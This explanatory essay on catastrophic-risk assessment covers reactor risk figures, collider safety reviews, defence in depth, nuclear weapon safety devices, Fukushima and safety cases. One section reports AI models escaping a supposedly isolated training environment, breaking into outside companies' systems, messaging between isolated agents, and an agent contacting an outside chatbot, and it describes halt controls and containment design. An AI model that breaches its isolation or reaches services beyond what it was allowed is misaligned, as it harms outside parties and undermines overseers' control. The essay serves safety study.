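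Wortman and colleagues conclude that the published figures are too low and that regulators should stop using them. They also argue that nobody can say how large the error is, because plants do not have enough data to measure how closely initiating events and failed safeguards are connected. Banning the figures seems excessive, since a biased estimate can still help engineers find a plant's weakest system, but the case against relying on the total is stronger.

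### What a clean record proves

Many dangerous technologies have had no accidents against which to check a prediction. Their defenders sometimes cite this clean record as evidence of safety. A calculation that Beckstead and Ord applied to natural hazards shows how much can be concluded from such a record. If the chance of disaster in each of n trials is p, the chance of no disaster in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n, so n trials without an accident allow 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n.

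A thousand reactor-years without core damage would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 333 per reactor-year. Demonstrating the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, at least twice the experience that Sornette and colleagues counted. The roughly eighty years without a nuclear war since 1945 are compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 4 per cent, which would make a war almost certain within a century. The true risk could be far lower, but that cannot be established from the record alone. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful because weapons and governments change.

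Nobody could collect enough trials to estimate the risk of a technology that could cause human extinction. Showing that the risk was below one in a million a year would take three million years.

### The case of the colliders

Physicists facing this problem looked for natural events that had already occurred and could serve as trials. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three fears about the Brookhaven collider before it opened. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet that converted it into strange matter. And if the vacuum is not in its most stable state, a violent enough collision could start a bubble of a more stable one, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

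To estimate the risk that the collider would destroy the vacuum, Jaffe and colleagues cited an estimate that cosmic rays had already caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached the Earth by now. The collider would cause about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime, so they concluded that the chance was below 2 in 10³⁶.

Strangelets were harder to rule out this way. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. But if only collisions between gold nuclei produced strangelets, or if strangelets survived only when they formed at rest, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that the collider was safe. The evidence from exploding stars does not rule out strangelets that decay after a fraction of a second, which would vanish in space before reaching a star but might last long enough in a laboratory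 to do harm.

Jaffe and colleagues thought these assumptions far-fetched. They relied mainly on theory and did not consider the evidence from space essential. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, even in tiny lumps, and a collision to produce such a lump with a negative charge. They considered each condition unlikely.

The argument about black holes proved less durable. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how it changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. Two years later, two teams calculated that the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN was then building, might create them if space had extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation, which physicists widely expect but had not observed. In 2004, a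 pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it. CERN then commissioned further work that did not depend on evaporation.

The resulting official review, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy had struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 such experiments on the Earth alone.

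There is an important difference between the two kinds of collision. A cosmic ray hits an almost stationary target, so any black hole it creates moves fast and might pass straight through the Earth. Two beams that meet head-on can create a slow one that stays. Ellis and colleagues answered in stages:

- Black holes should evaporate before they reach the walls of the detector.
- If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays created, and it has survived them for billions of years.
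- If they were stable and also had no charge, they could pass through the Earth but not through much denser stars, such as white dwarfs. Black holes that grew quickly would have destroyed those stars, and black holes that grew slowly would take billions of years to harm the Earth.

This is a strong argument, and outsiders can check it. But the people who made it were not independent. CERN's management commissioned the review, and four of its five authors worked at CERN. One of the four, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the paper that the argument about dense stars depended on. His co-author, Steven Giddings, expected to take up a visiting post at CERN.

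In 2010, John Ellis told a magazine that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion", though he added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate safety. Johnson sees this history as a pattern of finding new reasons for the same answer, but does not conclude that the collider was dangerous. Independent reviewers would have been hard to find, since CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists used it for their research.

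### Why the courts did not decide

Opponents asked several courts to stop the collider, but none of the suits reached a full hearing on whether it was safe. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes the early attempts. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because CERN has immunity under a treaty. The same plaintiff also failed to get German courts to make the German government use its membership of CERN to block the project. Wilson reports that Germany's constitutional court considered the theories of disaster unsubstantiated. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons.

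In the United States, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the federal agencies that had helped pay for the collider, arguing that the agencies should have studied its environmental effects first. The federal court in Hawaii dismissed the suit in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the dispute was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she ruled that the American contribution was too small to bring the project under the environmental law, and that the disagreement belonged in politics.

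The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that a speculative fear of future harm does not entitle anyone to sue. It added that an order against the US government would have changed nothing, because CERN controlled the collider and was not properly before the court.

American law allows judges to act before anyone is hurt. Johnson cites a 1946 case in which a railway tried to stop a coal mine from causing landslides onto its track. The trial judge thought a fatal landslide too unlikely to justify an order. The appeal judges disagreed, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But a landslide is a familiar danger, and both sides could call experts with no stake in the mine. Judges in the collider case would have had to assess a theory that few people outside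 the field understood. Johnson suggests that they examine what they can judge, such as whether the theory is well established, how careful the work was and whether the experts had reasons to be biased.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has assumed that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the possibility that it is not. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then:

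P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of an accident at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possible flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, to the roughly one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound. The total is about a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change it.

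Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. A statistical model of biomedical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The argument about exploding stars had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give it a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers predicted that a nuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

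The Brookhaven safety argument had the same gap as the argument from humanity's long survival. Both relied on evidence that only survivors can see, and that they would see even if such disasters were common elsewhere. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. They corrected the argument using evidence about when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

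That episode also shows the formula's main weakness, which is that someone must still choose a value for P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument does not make the danger real. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the value should be, so they worked backwards from a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, and a generous assumption that only 1 in 10,000 such arguments is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought CERN needed to defend a figure that low before going ahead. Many physicists would probably have found that easy, because a disaster would require many unlikely things to happen.

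The formula matters only where someone has identified a plausible way for a catastrophe to happen. Critics might object that it could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Earthquakes clearly could cause accidents at nuclear plants, so the formula applies to them. With the same assumptions about flaws, a Japanese estimate of 1 in 10 billion would rise a thousandfold, to about 1 in 10 million.

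The best remedy is several arguments that do not share a weakness. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a million. But arguments, like pumps, can fail from a common cause. If 5 per cent of the errors affected all three, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000.

CERN's arguments about black holes are better in one respect, because the argument about charge is most likely to hold when the argument about evaporation fails. The theory behind evaporation closely resembles the theory of how a black hole would lose its charge. If the physics of evaporation is wrong, black holes probably keep their charge, and the Earth's survival is then good evidence that they are harmless. However, the same small group presented all the arguments, so one blind spot could have affected them all. Ord and colleagues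 recommend that a second team try to demonstrate the danger while the first assesses it.

### Risk models for advanced AI

Few people offer a calculation that puts the risk from advanced AI at one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities of disaster people do claim are far from tiny and come from contested expert judgement. It argues that decision-makers must use such judgements anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice.

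Some researchers are trying to replace overall guesses with models of particular accidents and attacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how to adapt fault trees and event trees to AI. Analysts would set out each step from a dangerous capability to harm, then estimate how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be. Published models dealt mostly with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and usually covered only part of the path to harm.

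Most of the numbers developers had published were scores on tests of what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues regard such scores as an input to a risk estimate, much as a pump's failure rate is an input to core damage frequency. Analysts must largely estimate the other inputs, such as the number of attackers, from structured surveys that ask each expert for a best guess and a range.

The ranges widen quickly as analysts combine them. Suppose a model multiplies the number of groups seeking a pandemic pathogen, the chance that AI helps one of them to make it, and the chance that it spreads widely. If the experts' estimates of each quantity span a factor of ten, the highest result is a thousand times the lowest. The steps are also connected, since a group skilled enough to make a pathogen is probably better at releasing it. Touzet and colleagues found that published estimates tended to neglect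 such connections, which is the same mistake as treating the failures of two identical pumps as independent.

AI also lacks the records that made reactor assessments possible, such as counts of how often a type of pump fails. Developers train an AI system on data instead of designing its inner workings, and they cannot fully explain how it works, so its behaviour in a laboratory may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A new model may also differ so much from the last one that earlier failure rates no longer apply. Touzet and colleagues therefore want developers to update their risk models as test results and incident reports come in, and want independent experts to audit those risk models. They would combine the resulting estimates with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, but current AI systems are too opaque for anyone to give such guarantees.

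## Engineering so that failures stay contained

Engineers can limit the harm from a machine's failure even when they don't know how often it will fail. Their main approach, defence in depth, is to arrange successive safeguards so that no single failure leads to disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes these safeguards as "layers of overlapping provisions" and includes people's working habits as well as equipment.

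### Barriers and backups

In a typical water-cooled reactor, four barriers keep radioactive material away from the public. The uranium is in ceramic pellets, which retain most of the radioactive products. Sealed tubes of zirconium alloy hold the pellets, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes, and a concrete containment building surrounds the vessel. *NPP Safety* (gov.uz, 2026), an Uzbek government guide, states that engineers test the vessel at 250 atmospheres before it enters service.

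The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) uses five levels of protection for these barriers. Operators try to prevent abnormal conditions, correct any that arise, control the accidents that designers planned for, limit the damage from worse ones, and finally protect people outside the plant. Nuclear Engineering International reports, however, that after the Fukushima accident a group at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that defence in depth has no rigid definition because it is a philosophy. Without a rigid definition, it is difficult to say when a plant has enough defence in depth.

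Within each level, engineers rely on a few simpler principles:

- Redundancy means having more equipment than the job needs, such as two emergency pumps when one could cool the core.
- Diversity means using different kinds of equipment for the same job, such as an electric pump and a steam-driven one.
- Physical separation keeps backups apart so that one fire or flood cannot reach them all.
- Passive safety relies on natural forces, as when water drains into the core from a tank above it.
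- A fail-safe default puts a machine in its safest state when something breaks. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops them in and stops the chain reaction.

The nuclear industry learned the value of separating backup systems from a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the sealing material around some cables. Because cables for several backup systems ran close together, the fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. Staff had to improvise with other pumps to keep the core covered with water.

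Fail-safe defaults work only if the machine has a safe state. A train can stop when its brakes lose air pressure, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight. A reactor is in between, because radioactive decay continues after the chain reaction stops. The decay produces about 6 per cent of the reactor's full heat at first, and enough to melt the fuel for days afterwards.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. These demands conflict, because any switch that prevents an accidental explosion might also stick during a war. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how the US Army resisted an extra switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s because of this risk. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many of the safety devices in American weapons.

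Crews kept the nuclear material in the earliest bombs apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, consider this the ultimate form of safety, since the weapon did not exist until someone assembled it. But assembly took time, and military planners feared a surprise attack. In the late 1950s, designers began to seal the nuclear material inside the weapon and had to rely on switches to prevent an accidental detonation. Many of the switches ran on the aircraft's ordinary electricity supply, so a short circuit in a crash could operate them.

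On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One broke apart on impact, while the other came down by parachute, much as it would have in an attack. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, wrote that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. Only a "low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, and on other flights short circuits or human error had left the same kind of switch in the wrong position.

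Officials were meanwhile trying to decide how much danger was acceptable. One defence study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. In 1968, officials adopted far stricter limits of 1 in a million for each accident.

Officials also required every weapon to be one-point safe. If a weapon's chemical explosive is set off at a single point, as would probably happen in a crash or fire, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million. A 1966 accident at Palomares, Spain, had already shown why this mattered. The explosive in two bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering radioactive material, but neither bomb caused a nuclear explosion.

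Such low probabilities were hard to demonstrate because there had been too few accidents to estimate them from. Analysts had built elaborate fault trees on untested assumptions, such as that melting solder would always break a circuit. Sandia's new safety department tested the components and found that burned circuit boards could conduct electricity to the wrong places and that impacts could force switches closed. The engineers displayed the charred parts in a "burned board room" to persuade managers and visiting officials.

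Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety puts the parts needed for a detonation behind a barrier that blocks electricity and other energy. A rugged mechanical switch in the barrier, called a strong link, responds only to a complex coded signal that a fire or stray current is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong signal locks the switch in the safe position. The weapon does not contain the code until the crew deliberately arms it.

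No switch can survive every fire, so designers pair each strong link with a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails permanently under less severe conditions than the strong link. In a fuel fire, for example, a capacitor melts before the strong link gives way, so the weapon can no longer detonate. The two parts should be close together, because otherwise a local hot spot could destroy the strong link first.

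Designers usually put two strong links of different types in series. Nobody can test one switch often enough to show that it fails only once in a million accidents, so designers multiply the failure rates of independent sets of safeguards, as analysts do for a reactor's pumps. Weaver says that independence becomes harder to ensure as designs grow more complex. Plummer and Greenwood add that designers have sometimes lacked the space to give each strong link its own weak link.

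This method suits a technology whose first serious accident would be intolerable, because it does not require engineers to predict every crash. They only need to know how a few parts behave in heat, impact and electrical faults, and they can learn that by testing those parts to destruction.

Getting the devices into service took far longer than inventing them. Sandia designed its first strong links in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News (2013), but by 1990 only half the stockpile had the full set of features. The armed forces and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for refitting old weapons, so the features arrived mainly as new models replaced them. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, which also encouraged delay. In 1998, the oldest weapons still had no coded strong links, and engineers were struggling to fit them in.

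### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started. For about 50 minutes, the safeguards worked much as designed.

Then a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, most of which stood 10 metres above the sea. The owner had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, and a regulator too close to the industry had not made it prepare for a higher one. The water wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore and flooded most of the generators and electrical switchgear, much of which was in basements. It also flooded some of the batteries, which left operators without lights or working instruments. Over the next four days, three cores overheated and melted. The hot zirconium tubes reacted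 with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded in three of the reactor buildings.

Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency generators, but nearly all depended on equipment that one flood could reach. Three were cooled by air instead of seawater, and all three survived. Two of them couldn't supply their reactors because the water had ruined the connecting switchgear. The third kept running and supplied reactors 5 and 6, whose fuel was undamaged. Onagawa, a plant closer to the epicentre, stood nearly 15 metres above the sea and shut down safely.

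Reactor 1 also had a passive cooling system, in which steam condensed in a tank of water and flowed back by gravity. Its designers had set the valves to close if control power failed, because a lost signal might mean a broken pipe. When the batteries flooded, this fail-safe default probably shut off the cooling the reactor needed.

Even the four barriers around the fuel at Fukushima all depended on cooling. Without it, heat melted the pellets and tubes and then damaged the vessel, and rising pressure made the containment leak. The engineers had applied almost every textbook principle, but not to the risk that one flood would disable several defences. In the 1990s, the IAEA had listed external hazards and human failure among the causes that might defeat several levels of defence at once.

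### Are accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that small failures can combine in ways operators neither foresee nor quickly understand, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. Operators then cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water.

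Perrow believed that no organisation could manage both properties at once. People facing a surprise need freedom to work out what is happening, but a fast-moving process requires them to follow orders immediately. Safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact and may encourage people to take more risks. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

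Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that had surprisingly few accidents for such dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. On a carrier, orders normally come from the top, but even a junior sailor who sees danger can stop a landing. Authority can move to whoever knows most at the time, which Perrow had thought very hard to arrange. The Berkeley group, known as the high-reliability school, also attributed the low accident rates to overlapping checks, constant training and leaders who put safety first.

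The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the record of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected high-reliability theory to fit the record better, because the forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. But he found a series of near misses, many of which commanders had played down or failed to learn from.

During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so the alarm that rang there was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

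Another case supports Perrow's point about safeguards. American commanders kept a bomber flying near Thule, Greenland, to watch a radar station that warned of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968, a B-52 on this mission crashed near the base with four nuclear bombs aboard. If one had detonated, it could have destroyed both the station and the bomber, and commanders might have mistaken the silence for a Soviet attack.

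Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed well-run organisations were immune to accidents. The near misses cannot settle the dispute because they all ended safely. Sagan attributed much of this to luck, but the last safeguard may also have worked. Perrow's claim is also hard to test because it gives no date by which an accident must happen.

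The high-reliability school has less to offer when the first accident may leave no chance to learn from it. Carrier crews became good at their work through many thousands of landings, and they learned some lessons from fatal accidents. Strong links are a better answer to Perrow because they reduce the number of parts on which safety depends, but they protect only against accidental detonation. They could all have worked perfectly without stopping the fighters at Volk Field from taking off.

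### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Analysts use fault trees to look for failures, so they can miss dangerous interactions between parts that all work as specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such interactions. Analysts using STPA first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including managers, software and machinery. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could be dangerous and what might lead a person or program to give it.

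Leveson often cites an accident at an English chemical plant. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. One day it detected low oil in a gearbox just after adding the catalyst, when it had only begun to increase the water. It followed its instructions exactly and kept the water at a low flow, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

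STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe command | Example from the chemical plant |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The computer does not turn on the water after adding catalyst |
| Given when dangerous | The computer adds catalyst while the water is off |
| Badly timed or out of order | The computer turns on the water after the reactor has overheated |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The computer stops increasing the water before it reaches full flow |

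The accident belongs in the last row. Engineers who had drawn up this table beforehand could have written a simple rule to stop the software from adding catalyst until the water was at full flow.

STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot show that a plant meets a numerical risk limit. It also depends on analysts knowing which controls matter. Touzet and colleagues still list it among the methods they think analysts could adapt to advanced AI. One clear advantage is that analysts can study the people, software and commands around a model without understanding what happens inside it.

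### Containing AI during training

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software components. Agents that should have been isolated from one another also used this service to exchange messages.

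This was a common-cause failure, because one shared service undermined two kinds of isolation. OpenAI responded by removing some shared services and adding new network controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that these changes are meant to ensure that breaking into a single job or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. The company acknowledged that the work had caused great cost and delay.

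In November, the company published a fuller account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which applies defence in depth from training to public release. OpenAI combines four safeguards:

- alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend
- isolation and limits on what the model can reach
- filters that block dangerous requests and actions
- monitoring, with people ready to intervene

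OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it now trains frontier models offline. According to 日本時事新聞, a restricted environment limits what each model can access, a virtual machine separates the training job from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers so that engineers can find the gaps.

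An incident on 20 September showed why the company also needed a reliable way to stop a model. An agent working on a search task found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking the alert three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically and that staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In STPA's terms, the stop command was not provided when it was needed.

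*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central halt system that OpenAI has since introduced. Each research job has its own ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a person orders a halt, the software stops producing output for the job. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions temporarily to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs every model because researchers often change the code for individual jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the halt system itself fails.

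Stopping is a better default for a model in training than for a reactor, because a halted model produces no decay heat. But halting a model cannot retrieve anything it has already sent out, and software can do a lot in 35 seconds. Halting would also not stop a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

Isolation, physical separation and fail-safe halts carry over to frontier AI fairly well, because they act on computers and networks that people designed. The safety devices inside a nuclear weapon are much harder to imitate. Sandia's engineers know which part will melt first and at what temperature, but the developers of a trained model cannot point to a component whose failure would make dangerous behaviour impossible. They also cannot list every input that might cause such behaviour, whereas the designer of a strong link chooses the one signal that opens it. Each more capable model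 may also behave in new ways, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives this as a reason why it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

It is also harder to keep safeguards independent with AI. Unlike a fire, a model trained to solve difficult problems may search for gaps between barriers and find them. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the company trains the defenders in much the same way as the models they guard against, one flaw could affect both.

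Containment also gets weaker as a model becomes more useful. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets its employees use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The company calls this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring from then on. Weapons designers similarly gave up removable nuclear material so that bombs would be ready immediately. They eventually replaced that protection with strong and weak links, which they could test to destruction, but AI developers have no equivalent yet.

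## Licences, certificates and safety cases

Before anyone switches on a dangerous machine, its makers usually have to convince a regulator that their safeguards are good enough. Regulators use one of two approaches. In prescriptive licensing, the regulator writes detailed rules and checks that the applicant has followed them. In a safety-case regime, the regulator sets a broad goal and the operator must argue that its system meets it. That argument and its evidence make up the safety case, and the regulator tries to find fault with them.

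Prescriptive rules are easier to check than safety cases, but they suit only the machines and accidents that their authors had in mind. A safety case can cover something new. Its weakness is that the people who write it usually know the system better than the regulator does, and they want to conclude that the system is safe.

### A reactor licence, stage by stage

Reactor licensing in the United States is mainly prescriptive. Nearly all the American reactors now running got their licences in two steps, one for construction and one for operation. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the stages:

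1. The company submits a safety analysis report on the design, the site and the way the plant would respond to hypothetical accidents.
2. NRC staff compare the design with the regulations. They also look at local earthquakes and floods, the surrounding population, the emergency plans and the company's competence to run a reactor.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert group that proposed some of the first risk limits, makes its own review and reports to the commissioners.
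4. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a public hearing, in which opponents can ask to take part as full parties. The NRC can then issue a construction permit.
5. The company submits a final report on the finished design and its operating procedures. The staff and the committee review the plant again, and a second hearing takes place only if someone with an interest in the outcome asks for one.

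Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence that covers both steps. The application must list the inspections, tests and analyses that the company will perform on the finished plant, and the required result of each. The company cannot start the reactor until the NRC finds that the plant has met all these criteria. To save time, the company can use a design that the NRC has already certified or a site that it has already approved.

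Under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant normally has to prove its case, but the burden shifts as a project advances. The NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors* describes a "very narrow opportunity" for a public hearing when a plant with a combined licence is nearly ready for fuel. Opponents must show that the plant has failed or will fail one of its criteria. The NRC can change a certified design only if the design broke the rules in force when the agency certified it, or if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection. These limits protect a company that has spent billions of dollars, but they also make it harder to act on doubts that arise late.

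### Test flights and drug trials

Aviation authorities certify a design first and then each aircraft. In the US, a manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. They agree on which rules apply, and the FAA adds special conditions for features that the rules did not anticipate. The manufacturer must then show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design complies. For example, the wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and a full cabin of people must be able to get out in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. The FAA makes the final decision but lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf, a practice that critics attacked after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed.

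Drug companies have to prove that their products are safe and that they work. After laboratory and animal tests, a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test a drug on people. It usually starts with fewer than a hundred volunteers, to look for side effects and a tolerable dose. It then tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands, often comparing it with a placebo. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. Congress began requiring FDA approval before sale that year, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the US.

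Both systems work by exposing a few people to a danger before many. A test flight risks the crew, and an early drug trial risks a few dozen volunteers. If something goes wrong, the company can change the product or abandon it. This approach does not work for an engineered pathogen that spreads easily, or for an AI system that could copy itself out of a test environment, because the small trial might itself start the catastrophe. Approval of such a technology would have to rest much more on argument, and safety cases might help provide it.

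### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted it only after a disaster.

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil into the shared pipeline, which fed the fire. Many of the crew waited in the accommodation block for helicopters that could not land. The accident killed 167 people, most of whom died from smoke.

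Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, reported in 1990. Government inspectors had been checking platforms against detailed rules, and one had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster without finding the weaknesses in its system for controlling maintenance work. Cullen recommended that every operator should instead have to show, in a safety case, that it had identified and controlled the major dangers on its platform. Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992, operators could no longer run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case.

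In a very small part of such a case, the main claim might be that everyone aboard the platform can escape alive if gas catches fire there.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The fire burns out within 15 minutes | Monthly tests of the shut-off valves | Neighbouring platforms also stop pumping |
| The shelter keeps out smoke for two hours | A furnace test on a section of wall | The crew close the doors and vents |
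| Everyone can reach the lifeboats within one hour | Timed drills | The fire does not block the way |

The operator also has to explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim. Tests of the valves show only that the valves close. To show that a fire would last 15 minutes, the operator must also calculate how much gas would be left in the pipes and how fast it would burn. The regulator might then ask whether the crew held their drills at night, or who has checked that the neighbouring platforms will stop pumping. On Piper Alpha, the neighbouring platforms kept pumping, and fire and smoke cut the crew off from the lifeboats, so at least two of the three assumptions would have been wrong.

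No platform accident of that size has happened in British waters since. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that safety cases work, because such accidents were also rare before 1988 and the industry changed its equipment and training at the same time as it adopted safety cases.

### The Nimrod inquiry

A safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a pipe carrying very hot air. The designers had put the fuel and the pipe dangerously close together, and later modifications had increased the risk.

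The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier to find this kind of danger. But the people involved thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as documenting that. BAE Systems presented the job as finished in 2004, although it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not notice, and QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

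Thirty years of flying showed that such fires were rare, but it did not rule out the hazard. Some of that record also came from the aircraft's earlier design, before engineers added the refuelling equipment in the 1980s.

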